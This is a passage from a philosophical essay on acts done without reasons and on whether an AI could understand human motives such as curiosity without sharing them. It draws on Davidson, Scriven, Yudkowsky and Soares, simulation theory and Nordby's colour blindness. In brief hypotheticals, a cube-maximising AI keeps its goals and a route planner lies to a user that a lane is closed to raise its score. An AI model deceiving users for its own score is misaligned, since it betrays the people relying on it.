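Acts without reasons don't have to be emotional. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans can calmly take one with no reason to prefer it to the others. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in a paper for the *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* issue of *Social Research* (1978).

Suppose any can on the shelf is worth 80 pence more to a shopper than going without, so she has a reason to take one. The left can and the right can are worth the same to her, so she has no reason to choose one over the other. She takes the left one. Her hand doesn't slip, and she knows which can she is reaching for.

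She could try to give herself a reason by adopting a rule, such as always taking the can on the left. That would save time, but always taking the can on the right would save just as much, so she would have to pick between the rules. If she tosses a coin, she has to decide whether heads means left or right. At some point she has to do something without a reason for doing it that way, or leave without soup.

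A defender of Davidson can fairly respond that taking the left can and taking a can of soup are one action under two descriptions, and that the shopper's reason explains it under the second. Someone who picks therefore does have a reason for her action, but her reasons don't settle everything she does on purpose. Wanting soup doesn't explain why the shopper took the left can rather than another, so if someone asks her "why that one?", she can correctly answer "no particular reason".

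Ullmann-Margalit thinks that picking is pervasive, especially in commercial societies, where life would be much harder if people tried to choose every time. She also suggests that picking may underlie what we are "at the core of our being". One interpretation is that our reasons depend on what we already care about, so we may have had no such reasons to start caring about those things.

That idea is harder to assess than the soup case. People facing a large decision are often torn, which is different from being indifferent. A penny off one of the cans would give the shopper a reason to take it and settle the matter. But someone who can't decide between becoming a nurse or a carpenter will probably stay undecided if one job's pay rises by a few pounds. She may still have to choose without a decisive reason, but she has plenty of reasons on each side, while the shopper has none for either can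 in particular.

### Acting badly to prove a point

The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *Notes from Underground* (1864) offers what looks like a more dramatic case. He attacks the idea that people would always act in their own interest if they knew what it was. He imagines that science has worked out the laws of human behaviour and tabulated everyone's future actions like logarithms, and that people live prosperously in a "Palace of Crystal" with nothing left to want. Even then, he says, a man would deliberately do something harmful and stupid, simply to prove that he is a man and not a piano key that the laws of nature play.

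The narrator expects his opponents to reply that this is "advantage all the same". He half accepts the point, calling free choice the "most advantageous advantage", but insists that it breaks every list of advantages anyone draws up. Hannon explains this by saying that freedom can't have a relative weight in a ranking, because people will pursue it however much peace, prosperity or wealth they lose.

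This explanation isn't enough by itself, because a list can rank free choice above any amount of anything else, as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B. The narrator's want causes trouble instead because it refers to the list.

Suppose a chart of a man's interests gives 5 points to taking a medicine and 0 to skipping it, and so recommends taking it. But he also gets 8 points from defying the chart, so he skips the medicine (8 against 5). If someone shows him a corrected chart that recommends skipping it, taking the medicine becomes the defiant choice. It is now worth 5 + 8 = 13, against 0 for skipping, so he takes it. No chart he reads can recommend what he will do. If defiance were worth only 3 points, he would take the medicine (5 against 3), and the original chart would match what he does.

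On Davidson's account, Dostoevsky's narrator clearly has a reason. He wants to show that he isn't a piano key, and he believes that acting against his interest will show it. Anscombe reads Milton's Satan similarly. When Satan says "Evil be thou my good", we can ask what is good about evil, and in a passage that Kirwin quotes, she answers "my intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". Velleman complains that this gives us "a rather sappy Satan", who is still pursuing something he finds worthwhile. Velleman wants to allow for a Satan who rejects every kind of good. Dostoevsky's narrator doesn't go that far, at least when he is trying to prove something, because he thinks his independence is precious and says so at length.

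He also talks about caprice, and says that it is sometimes very pleasant to smash things. If he sticks out his tongue on a whim, with no argument in mind, he may well be acting for no reason, even if he later cites the whim as evidence that he is free. But if he sticks it out *in order to* supply that evidence, he has a reason. His famous case is therefore one of perversity, and it supports the view in this section less than the soup can example does.

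### Predictions that a contrarian hears

The narrator's other fear is that someone will be able to tell him what he is going to do. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, examines people who are motivated to prevent this. He calls a person *contrapredictive* if falsifying a prediction is worth more to them than any difference between their options. In symbols, the condition is

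u > max ū − min ū

where ū is the value of an option to the person when someone has predicted it, and u is the value of doing something unpredicted. The man with the medicine meets this condition when defiance is worth 8, since 8 is more than 5 − 0. He fails it when defiance is worth 3.

Suppose the woman at the corner is in this mood, and her friend tells her whether she will take the lane or walk straight on. She then does the opposite of what her friend predicted. Those are her only two options, so any prediction her friend announces to her will be false.

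The friend can still predict her in private. He can use her contrariness by writing "lane" on a piece of paper, keeping it in his pocket and saying aloud, "You'll walk straight on." She then takes the lane, as he predicted.

Defying a prediction doesn't require free will or chance. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Such a box is easy to build and could follow fixed physical laws. The narrator's defiance is therefore poor evidence that he is more than a piano key.

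A contrarian can also defeat some vaguer predictions. Scriven points out that if someone predicts she will pick from one half of the options *r* per cent of the time, she can do so (100 − *r*) per cent of the time instead. When *r* is 50, this would make the prediction true, but she could defeat it by always picking from the same half.

Predictions about groups are often safer. Scriven discusses Herbert Simon's result that a pollster can sometimes announce an exact percentage and be right, even though the announcement changes votes. Suppose that 59% of voters would support a candidate if there were no poll, and that she loses half a point for every point the announced figure is above 50. If the pollster announces 56%, she loses 3 points and gets 56%. This works because the voters respond gradually, whereas a single contrarian switches from one option to the other, so no prediction in between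 can match what she does. Scriven adds that an electorate can behave like the contrarian if enough people switch sides as soon as the poll shows a candidate winning.

Scriven argued for the stronger claim that even secret predictions can fail in principle. If the contrarian knows everything the predictor knows and can calculate well enough, she can work out the prediction and then defy it. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that this argument assumes, without saying so, that both can finish their calculations, and they see no reason to believe it. The predictor has to work out what the contrarian will do, including her calculations about him, and she has to work out his calculations about her, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other has to. If the predictor finishes and the contrarian runs out of time, his prediction stands, but if he can't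 finish, he has to guess.

Their objection doesn't affect the simpler argument. Ismael notes that extra time and computing power don't help a predictor who has to reveal the prediction, because the contrarian always responds after hearing it. Philosophers still disagree about how to reconcile this with the idea that a perfect intelligence could predict everything in a world of fixed laws. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the existing solutions are inadequate.

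The announcement fails because of how the contrarian uses it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes two questions a person can ask about her own future. She can ask whether she will lose, which calls for evidence, or whether *to* lose, which calls for considerations for or against losing. The friend offers his prediction as an answer to the first question, but the contrarian treats it as a consideration bearing on the second.

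This shows that prediction and understanding are each possible without the other. Nobody can tell the contrarian what she will do and be right, yet she is very easy to understand. She took the lane because her friend said she wouldn't. Scriven held that such an action can in principle be explained exactly even when it can't be predicted. A friend whose private predictions always come true may have noticed only that she does the opposite of whatever he says, and he could predict Ismael's box just as well. The argument leaves open whether he knows what she gets out of defying him.

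### When an AI should stop asking for reasons

According to Anscombe, a series of "What for?" questions ends once a person has said what is desirable about the thing they want. If the view in this section is right, the questions can also end earlier, when the person saw nothing desirable in the act. Part of understanding such an act is knowing that the person had no reason for it, so an AI that always supplied a reason would misunderstand it.

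A program that mistakes a pattern in someone's picking for a preference can make wrong predictions. Suppose a shopping program records that a woman has taken the left-hand can on six trips out of ten. It infers that she prefers that can and values the difference at 2 pence, so it predicts that she will pay a penny more for it. But when the shop raises the price of that can by a penny, she takes the other one every time, because she never preferred the left-hand can.

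An AI could make a similar mistake about Jane. If it decided that she was trying to injure Joan, it would expect her to stop on learning that damaging photographs doesn't hurt the people in them, but Jane already knows that. She would be much more likely to stop if she learned that Joan had not done the thing she hates her for, because that bears on her hatred.

An AI that believed everyone who said "no reason" would make the opposite mistake. It would miss the point that Dostoevsky's narrator is trying to prove, and it would have nothing to ask the man with green books all over his roof. People can also have reasons they haven't noticed or would rather not mention. The AI therefore has to judge each case from the available evidence. An act that took hours of planning or cost a lot of money probably had a purpose. If a person wouldn't mind swapping what she took for the alternative, she probably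 had no reason to prefer the one she took. If she would have given up on learning that the act couldn't achieve some result, she was probably aiming at that result.

The woman's detour was unplanned and took little effort. If she would have shrugged and walked on had the lane been closed, an AI could reasonably report that she turned on purpose, perhaps because she was restless, but wanted nothing in particular from the lane. The AI could still investigate what made her restless, but if it kept asking what she had wanted there, she could only repeat herself or make something up.

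## The view that an AI can understand a motive it does not share

Suppose the woman turned into the lane out of curiosity. On one view, an AI that has never been curious can still work this out. It needs to know what triggers curiosity and what curiosity leads people to do, and it can know this the way a doctor knows about an illness she has never had.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous, hold a view of this kind. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would develop human feelings such as curiosity and therefore treat people well. Their main claim is about what such an AI would want, and they mostly assume that it would understand what people want. A defender of the view therefore has to build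 the case from their examples and from older work in philosophy.

### Curiosity and calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an agent that never investigated anything new would do badly. But an agent doesn't have to enjoy discovery to investigate. It can estimate how useful some information is likely to be and seek it when it is worth the effort.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent without curiosity could still learn when to investigate something odd. The difficulty is that a curious person who pokes at an odd-looking patch of dirt may find buried treasure, and it is hard to see what calculation would have recommended poking. They reply that people already have instincts about which oddities deserve a look. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious and a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, but nobody wonders in the morning why their hand is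 still attached to their wrist. An agent without these instincts could study past cases in which idle poking led to something useful and adopt a policy, such as always investigating squawks but digging up patches of ground only when digging takes little effort. It could then adjust the policy as it saw what worked.

Two agents could therefore poke at the same patch of dirt, one because it wants to know what is there and the other because poking is a good policy. They would behave differently elsewhere, since people's curiosity is a poor guide to what would help them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long satisfied with the idea that an angry Thor throws lightning bolts, while students often find the real explanation dull, although it is much more useful. An AI's model of human curiosity would have to include this bias. It would also have to include the fact that people enjoy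 following their curiosity, approve of enjoying it, and may even feel some kinship with a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) makes a similar argument about novelty. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. At first it would devote a lot of its resources to looking for better methods, because it could use any improvement for a long time. As improvements became rarer it would search less, and in the end it would mostly repeat the best method it knew. People, by contrast, want a steady supply of new things for its own sake. They also have particular ideas about what counts as new. If every pixel in a video game level changes colour slightly, players still regard it as the same level. To predict the woman's walks, an AI would need to know what counts as new to her. A freshly painted gate probably wouldn't make the lane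 new to her again, although a simple change detector would register it.

One reader replied that plenty of people are happy to do the same thing year after year, and asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or only his own. This is a fair warning against basing a model of human motives on one person. The AI needs to know how much novelty matters to this particular woman, who had walked home the same way hundreds of times.

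### What the lane is worth

We can work out what the lane would be worth to an agent that only calculates. For such an agent,

value of looking = chance of a shortcut × minutes saved per walk × walks left

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the lane is a shortcut that would save the woman 5 minutes per walk, and she will walk home another 200 times before she moves away. Finding out would take her 10 minutes this evening. If the lane is a shortcut, she will save 5 × 200 = 1,000 minutes. If it isn't, she will go back to her usual road. On average, looking would save her 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 minutes, which is 10 more than it would take, so a calculating agent in her place would try the lane.

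The information is valuable here only because it could change how she walks home later, so it loses value as her move approaches. When she has 100 walks left, looking is worth exactly the 10 minutes it takes. On the day before she moves, she has no later walks to shorten, so looking is worth nothing. A more careful calculation might add something for unforeseeable benefits, but if one lane in 500 held something worth two hours to her, this would add only about a quarter of a minute.

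She may go in anyway. People who are about to leave a place often want to see the parts of it they have always walked past. An AI that assumes she reasons as it does will wrongly predict that she walks straight on, even though its arithmetic is correct.

The AI could instead treat her curiosity as a fact about her and try to measure it. Suppose that on holiday, in towns she never expected to see again, she often spent up to 12 minutes looking down an unfamiliar street, but rarely longer. She can't have been looking for a shorter route for future walks there. The AI could estimate that when she is in the mood, seeing somewhere new is worth about 12 minutes to her in itself, and add this to the sum.

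| Walks left | Value of information | Cost | Prediction if she only calculates | Prediction if she is also curious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 10 | turns in (+10) | turns in (+22) |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | walks on (−5) | turns in (+7) |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | walks on (−10) | turns in (+2) |

With 200 walks left, both models make the same prediction, so the AI couldn't work out which one is right by seeing her turn into the lane. Their predictions differ later on. On the last evening, the AI would walk past the lane if it were in her place, but it can still correctly predict that she won't.

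Neither model explains why she waited so long, and the novelty bonus doesn't either. A calculating agent would have gone in on the first evening, when doing so could have shortened the most future walks. With the curiosity model, the AI would still have to find out what puts her in the mood to go in.

### Why foreseeing happiness is not enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a very intelligent AI could model curiosity well, and work out how pleasant it is, without wanting any for itself. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. This AI considers turning itself into a mind that pursues happiness. It correctly predicts that its future self would be happy and would never want to change back. But its future self would also use some of its resources on being happy and so make fewer cubes, so the AI decides not to change.

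Suppose the AI would make a million cubes if it stayed as it is and 700,000 if it became happy. It would stay as it is, because it chooses whichever option produces more cubes. It also predicts how happy its future self would be, but ten times as much happiness would not change its choice. It would agree to become happy if that let it make more than a million cubes.

Yudkowsky and Soares then reverse the example by imagining an alien who offers you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. Once you had taken it, you would beg to stay that way, because changing back would mean fewer cubes. Hardly anyone would see this as a reason to take the pill.

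On this view, an AI would see a pill for curiosity much as we would see a drug that delighted us whenever we opened a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but the delight wouldn't help anyone buy groceries, and some people might get hooked on opening and closing the door without going anywhere.

The cube maximiser is imaginary, so it can show at most that a mind could foresee a pleasure without wanting it. Some people may think that nobody can fully grasp a pleasure without being at least slightly drawn to it. They would say that the AI's simulation of happiness must be incomplete, and the example gives them no independent reason to change their minds. The pill example is more persuasive because readers can check whether they can imagine a cube lover's satisfaction without being drawn to it, though they may be imagining it only vaguely.

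Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AIs to have messy goals, and they allow that large language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Such an AI might have its own kind of curiosity. It could then make the opposite mistake from the calculating agent and assume that the woman's curiosity works like its own.

### Understanding people by means of a theory

The philosophical basis for this view is the *theory theory*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), its defenders hold that we understand other people the way scientists understand things they can't observe, by using a theory about hidden causes. Here the causes are beliefs, desires and other mental states, and the theory consists of principles that connect them with what people perceive and do. One principle is that, other things being equal,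 people do what they believe will get them what they want.

Few people could state many of these principles. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, compares them to grammar, since speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that children build the theory much as scientists do, by testing and revising their ideas, while others think that much of it is innate. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, use "theory" so broadly that a theory need not include any general laws.

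If the theory theory is right, even humans can understand one another without sharing a motive. The woman's friend understands her because he knows certain things about curiosity. He may have learned some of them by being curious himself, but an AI could learn them from experiments, records of behaviour and what people say about themselves.

The main rival is the *simulation theory*, according to which we understand people by running through their situation in our own minds. Stich and Nichols compare the two theories to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can work it out from the plane's specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or build a model of the plane and see what it does. Simulation theorists think that people use their own minds as the model.

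Leading simulation theorists accept that simulation works only between similar minds. As the encyclopedia's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) recounts, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, the answer depends on his knowledge of physics. Alvin Goldman and Jane Heal replied that this is true of bridges, which are nothing like people, but that people are similar enough to use themselves as models of each other. A purely calculating AI is in roughly the same position with the woman as Dennett is with the bridge. If it imagines itself at the corner on her last evening, it will conclude that it would walk on. Both sides can therefore agree that the AI needs a theory, though they may disagree about how much it could understand with one.

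Humans may also need a theory in some cases where a person acts without a reason. Heal thinks simulation works only when one mental state leads rationally to another. If a woman wants sushi and believes she can order it by calling a particular restaurant, an observer can reason from this that she will call. But if she has taken a drug, the observer has to know what the drug does to people. Restlessness seems closer to the drug if it leads the woman to go down the lane without making the lane look any better to her. In that case, having been restless himself helps her friend mainly because it taught him what restlessness does.

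*Sympathetic Minds* (Yudkowsky, 2009) applies the contrast to AI. Humans predict each other by making their own brains behave like other people's, but Yudkowsky thinks an AI could instead build a model of the person and keep it separate from its own goals. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994) considers a similar case, in which someone carries around a "spare mind" for predicting others. Heal points out that on Stich and Nichols's definition, a person who consulted a spare mind would be using a theory, while a person who used their own mind would not. She doubts that anything very central to the philosophy of mind depends on this difference.

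But if an AI's model of the woman is so detailed that it amounts to a second mind, something inside the AI may be curious, even if the AI never acts on that curiosity. A critic could then say that the AI understands her curiosity only because it contains a copy of it. The view is easier to test on an agent that knows a lot about an experience but contains no copy of it.

### A vision scientist who cannot see colour

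Knut Nordby, a vision scientist, was completely colour-blind but knew enough about colour vision to test other people's, including his parents'. In *Vision in a Complete Achromat*, he recalls that when he was a child, people found it funny to ask him the colours of scarves and ties. He defended himself by memorising the colours of his own clothes and learning some rules, such as that very dark glass was usually cobalt blue and slightly lighter glass was usually bottle green. This fooled some people into thinking that he could see colours.

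Rules of this kind fail when an object has an unusual colour. Nordby had a similar problem with reading, because he couldn't make out the letters in ordinary books. At five, he memorised a picture book and recited it while turning the pages. His parents nearly believed he could read, but one day he turned two pages at once and carried on reciting.

Nordby later found a better way to tell colours apart. His teacher had put up cards with the vowels in red and the consonants in black, and they all looked the same to him. Early one autumn morning, with the room lights on, he suddenly saw that the vowels were dark grey while the consonants were still black. He realised that colours can look different under different lights, and from then on he used this to distinguish them. Unlike the memorised rules, this method worked on objects he had never seen before.

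An AI could know about curiosity in either way. If it has only a list of the evenings when the woman turned off her usual road, it is like Nordby reciting the picture book. Knowing that she loses interest in a street once someone has told her what is there would be more like his method with the lights.

A friend of Nordby's family who could see colours was misled by her own experience and assumed that he saw what she saw. She decided that his parents had never bothered to teach him the names of colours, and she often tried to train him before she gave up. The calculating agent makes the same kind of mistake when it assumes that the woman reasons as it does.

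Nordby's knowledge didn't tell him what red looks like, and an AI could likewise know a great deal about curiosity without knowing how it feels. His case is also limited because he shared so much else with the people around him. He could see shapes and shades of grey, and he describes his childhood curiosity as unbounded. He shows that someone can use knowledge to make up for one missing experience, at least for many purposes. An AI with no human wants would have to make up for all of them at once, and Nordby's case gives us little idea how well it would manage.

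### Predicting, understanding and caring

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the common argument that a smart enough AI would truly understand people's pain and therefore care about it. The argument is tempting partly because predicting, understanding and caring about people often go together in humans.

Predicting people doesn't require understanding them, as the case of the contrarian and her friend showed. An AI would need to know what drew the woman into the lane, and what would have put her off, to understand why she turned into it. Caring would require the AI to give some weight in its own choices to whether she gets what she wants.

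Understanding a motive doesn't guarantee caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It uses up a galaxy trying every plausible kind, then eats the best one forever. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care. Similarly, a shopkeeper might leave a curtain half open at the back of the shop because he knows that people will want to see what is behind it and will pass more shelves on the way. He understands their curiosity and uses it to sell them things. Conversely, a father may love his toddler and have no idea why she squashes her banana.

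*Sympathetic Minds* distinguishes empathy, which is predicting people by imagining ourselves in their place, from sympathy, which is feeling what we believe they feel. Yudkowsky thinks humans evolved both, but that an AI could do without either because it could predict people by other means.

Some of Yudkowsky's critics agree that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. The economist Caplan (2016), replying to Yudkowsky's case that AI is dangerous, accepts that AIs are not "automatically nice". Yudkowsky also denies *moral internalism*, roughly the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it. But even if this view is true, an AI could know that the woman finds the lane attractive without judging it right to let her explore it. It could therefore understand her and still have no motive to help.

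We would need different evidence to show that an AI can predict the woman, understand her, or care about her. We can test prediction by counting how often the AI is right about her walks. We can test understanding by asking it what would have stopped her and then checking the answer. To test whether it cares, we have to see what it does when her detour works against its own goals. A route planner that understood her perfectly might still tell her falsely that the lane is closed if that raised its own score.

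### Whether a theory fails in new cases

Critics can object that a theory built from the outside works only in situations like those it was built from. Suppose a hearse is parked at the entrance to the lane on the woman's last evening. Her friend knows immediately that she won't stroll in to look around. An AI that has learned only that she likes new things might predict that she is more likely to go in, because she has never seen a hearse there. Its designers could add a rule about hearses, but they could never list everything else that might matter, such as a smell of gas or a couple arguing.

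Heal gives a general version of this worry. She accepts that we may know general truths, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she suggests that there may be no theory humans could know that would let us predict what someone with particular beliefs and a particular desire will do. She doesn't try to prove this, but she points to the difficulty researchers have had in explaining how we take account of background knowledge. One example is the *frame problem*, roughly the problem of working out which of countless facts are relevant to a decision. According to Heal, we make specific predictions about people by thinking through the same things they are thinking about.

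An AI that knew enough about the world could do this too. It could work out, without being curious, that a hearse probably means a grieving family is nearby and that strangers usually keep their distance. According to Heal, we think about other people's thoughts by using our own ability to think about the same subjects. The AI would therefore have to be able to think about lanes and funerals, but it wouldn't obviously have to like exploring lanes. It could do the thinking itself and substitute the woman's wants for its own. Someone who replies this way gives up the idea that the AI could get all its predictions from a list of psychological principles, but still holds that it doesn't have to share her motive.

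It is less clear that the AI could understand someone when the motive itself is surprising. Research on Huntington's disease, which damages the brain, gives the critics some support. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* reports that people with the disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, even though they can see the faces and still know about disgust. But they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues, and the philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people use both simulation and theory. These findings show that ordinary knowledge of disgust isn't enough for every task, but an AI with much more detailed knowledge, for example of how disgust moves the muscles of the face, might still succeed.

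Yudkowsky thinks that if humans couldn't use their own minds as a guide, they couldn't work out in a single lifetime how other minds work. His confidence that an AI could do it therefore depends on the AI being much better than humans at building theories.

Friends also make mistakes in new situations. People tend to assume that others share their state of mind, including what they know. A friend who knows that the lane leads to a yard full of bins may predict that the woman won't bother with it, forgetting that she doesn't know what is there. A fair test would therefore compare the AI's predictions with her friend's in situations neither has seen her in before.

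For example, suppose the council puts up a "No through road" sign at the lane while she still has 200 walks left. The lane can no longer be a shortcut, so the value of the information falls from 20 minutes to zero, and a model that assumes she only calculates predicts that she will walk on. In the curiosity model, going in is still worth a net 12 − 10 = 2 minutes, unless the sign has satisfied her curiosity. The AI can make this prediction without having seen her react to such a sign. If it kept getting cases like this right, it would be hard to argue that it had only memorised her habits. If her friend predicted them correctly and the AI kept getting them wrong, the friend would probably be relying on something missing from the AI's theory.

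## The view that understanding requires being able to share the motive

The woman's friend knew that a hearse would keep her out of the lane without being taught a rule about hearses. Some philosophers would say he understands her because unfamiliar streets have tempted him too, so he can imagine standing at the corner and notice what would draw him in or put him off. If understanding a motive requires being able to share it, an AI that could never feel the temptation might predict the woman's walks but would not understand them.

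### Explaining nature and understanding people

The best-known slogan for this idea comes from the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*: "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". In this sense, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws, as a physicist does with a falling stone, while understanding an action or a text means grasping its meaning. Later readers often took Dilthey to be recommending empathy, but *How is empathy related to understanding?* notes that he seldom used the German word for it. Other German writers of his century expected historians to check their sources and study the language of the period, as well as imagine themselves in another person's place.

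The sociologist Max Weber thought that being able to share a motive helps us understand it, but that some understanding is possible without this ability. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he describes a man chopping wood. Anyone can see what the man is doing, but to understand why, an observer has to know whether he is earning a wage, collecting firewood or working off a fit of rage. Weber thought we understand rage more easily the more prone to it we are. But he also repeated the saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar. He held that the further someone's ultimate values are from ours, the harder it is to share them in imagination, and that we can sometimes grasp such values only intellectually.

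The philosopher R. G. Collingwood asked for more in *The Idea of History* (1946). He held that a historian who reads an emperor's edict must *re-enact* the emperor's thought by thinking through the problem the emperor faced, considering the alternatives, and seeing for himself why the emperor chose as he did. But Collingwood applied this only to thought, and he regarded impulses and appetites as natural processes outside history. If the woman turned on impulse, his method may not apply to her.

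Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected that empathy can suggest an explanation but can't justify it. The friend may realise that he would have turned into the lane too, but this doesn't show that people like the woman generally do so in her situation. The philosopher Karsten Stueber accepts that explanations of actions rely on generalisations about beliefs and desires. He replies that we can't tell from them which of a person's beliefs and desires were her reasons, because that depends on what else she thought and wanted. The observer has to think the situation through himself to judge what was relevant. Stueber's reply applies well to the case of the hearse, since many things the woman knows about funerals bear on whether to go in. It applies less well to her original turn, because she may not have been weighing anything.

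### How re-enactment works

In the 1980s, Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman turned this tradition into the simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a chess player who wants to know what her opponent will do next. She

1. imagines being in her opponent's place, with the opponent's aims and beliefs,
2. lets her own mind make a decision on that basis, and
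3. attributes the decision to her opponent.

Her decision-making runs "off-line", meaning that she doesn't act on the result. Similarly, an observer can predict that a woman will order sushi without wanting any himself at the time, but his mind has to be able to work with an imagined want.

Goldman thinks that the observer also has to look inward and recognise the state the simulation has produced. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, considers this step unnecessary. He argues that people start from a world they assume they share with others. If a woman steps sideways, we look at the path and see a puddle, usually without needing to think about her beliefs. If she looks pleased or frightened, we look around for something pleasing or frightening, using our own emotional responses to find it. We correct for differences only when this fails, as when a man looking at his phone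 walks into the puddle.

On Gordon's account, the friend would look down the lane for something appealing. If he hates walking, he would have to set that dislike aside, much as an actor does when playing someone unlike himself. This takes effort, so simulation theorists expect people to mistakenly attribute their own reactions to others.

Frank Jackson argued that simulation depends on a theory that people are psychologically alike, since it works only between similar minds. Simulation theorists can reply that the minds only have to be similar, and the observer doesn't have to know that they are. This is a good defence of simulation between humans, but an AI could follow the three steps without discovering that its own mind was too different from the woman's.

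### When there is no goal to reason from

If the woman had been running because she wanted to catch a bus and saw that it was about to leave, an AI could have understood her quite easily. Any agent that can plan can see why running would make sense, even if it has no interest in buses.

The man who steps only on dark paving stones isn't trying to achieve anything further, so there is no plan to work out. Once an observer knows this, the only thing left to understand is why the game appeals to him. An observer who has played similar games can remember or imagine the appeal, but one who hasn't can apparently only note that the man likes it. Acts done for their own sake are therefore the strongest case for the view that understanding requires being able to share the motive.

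An observer can at least work out that someone is acting without a reason. *My Action, My Self* (Bläsing and Sauzet, 2018) mentions research on how people interpret movements with no obvious external goal. When observers couldn't find such a goal, or the movements seemed a poor way to achieve one, they tended to conclude that the person was moving for the sake of the movement. An AI could reach the same conclusion by elimination, but it still wouldn't know what was attractive about moving that way.

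These acts are also hard for some simulation theorists to explain. Heal, like Collingwood, thinks that re-enactment works where one thought leads rationally to another, but the man on the paving stones is hardly reasoning at all. To account for how we understand him, a simulation theorist must explain how an observer could re-create an attraction. A 2003 brain-imaging study of emotion offers a possible model. Participants watched films of disgusted faces and later inhaled foul smells, and the same brain area, the left anterior insula, responded to both. Perhaps the friend similarly feels a little of the lane's attraction when he imagines the woman at the corner. But a whim, unlike disgust, usually doesn't show clearly on a person's face, so it is unclear how the friend would detect it.

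Even if he can re-create the attraction, he may still not know when she will act on it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation suggests that we can typically see only which options would attract someone, so we aren't surprised when they choose one.

### A saucer of mud

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything and just wants it. A listener who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it, perhaps that the mud was a symbol of something or that he found it delightful. Anscombe thinks the man would be talking nonsense if he replied that no answer was needed because people can want anything at all.

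The listener knows what the man wants and can make some predictions. The man will presumably accept a saucer of mud and refuse a saucer of sand. But the man's want still doesn't make sense to the listener.

Suppose the route planner plans for both this man and the woman. It gives her a bonus for unfamiliar lanes and him one for saucers of mud, and it can plan equally well for both. But most people would find what she wants natural and what he wants baffling. If the planner can't detect this difference, it lacks something that a stranger to both of them would have. This is perhaps the best argument that a correct model of someone's wants isn't enough for understanding.

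A defender of the theory-based account can reply that an AI could learn the difference by studying how people react to each other's explanations. It could find that novelty, quiet and danger make a want intelligible to them, and that mud usually doesn't. People who think a motive must be shareable would answer that the AI would then know which wants *humans* find intelligible, without finding any of them intelligible itself. The two sides could agree about everything the AI can do and still disagree about whether it understands.

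Anscombe requires the man in her example to say what is desirable about the mud, but she doesn't say that his listener must be able to desire it. That further claim needs its own argument.

It is also hard to say how similar the listener's motives would have to be. Suppose the man explains that the mud smells of the river where he played as a child. Most people would now understand him, even if they have never wanted mud, because they have missed places too. So the listener doesn't need to be able to share his exact desire. But if being able to want *something* were enough, the route planner would qualify, since in a thin sense it wants early arrivals. The view needs a standard between these two, or it has to allow, as Weber does, that understanding gets gradually harder as people's values diverge.

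### The bat and the lion

Two famous examples seem to support the view, but neither is directly about motives. The first comes from Thomas Nagel (not the Nagel who writes about curiosity). In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he says that a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. If a man imagines flying at dusk and catching insects in his mouth, he learns at most what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel argues that we can grasp facts of this kind only from a point of view similar enough to the bat's.

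Nagel accepts that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. A zoologist can know that a bat swerved because it was hungry and had detected a moth, without knowing what the echoes are like for the bat. If an AI is in the zoologist's position with respect to the woman, it can't know what her curiosity feels like. That would prevent it from understanding her motive only if understanding a motive requires knowing how it feels, which Nagel's argument doesn't show.

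The other example is Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Shortly before, he describes arriving in a country with entirely strange traditions. We might master the language and still not understand the people, and not because we didn't know what they were saying to themselves. On a common reading, he means that understanding what someone says depends on sharing enough of their way of life. He offers no detailed argument about lions, and we would arguably understand a lion that said it was hungry.

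Wittgenstein's remark is about whether we could understand the lion, not whether it could understand us. But his traveller is a useful comparison for a large language model, because he speaks the language fluently and still fails to understand the people. A model's fluent talk about whims therefore doesn't settle whether it understands them.

### Learning a movement while blindfolded

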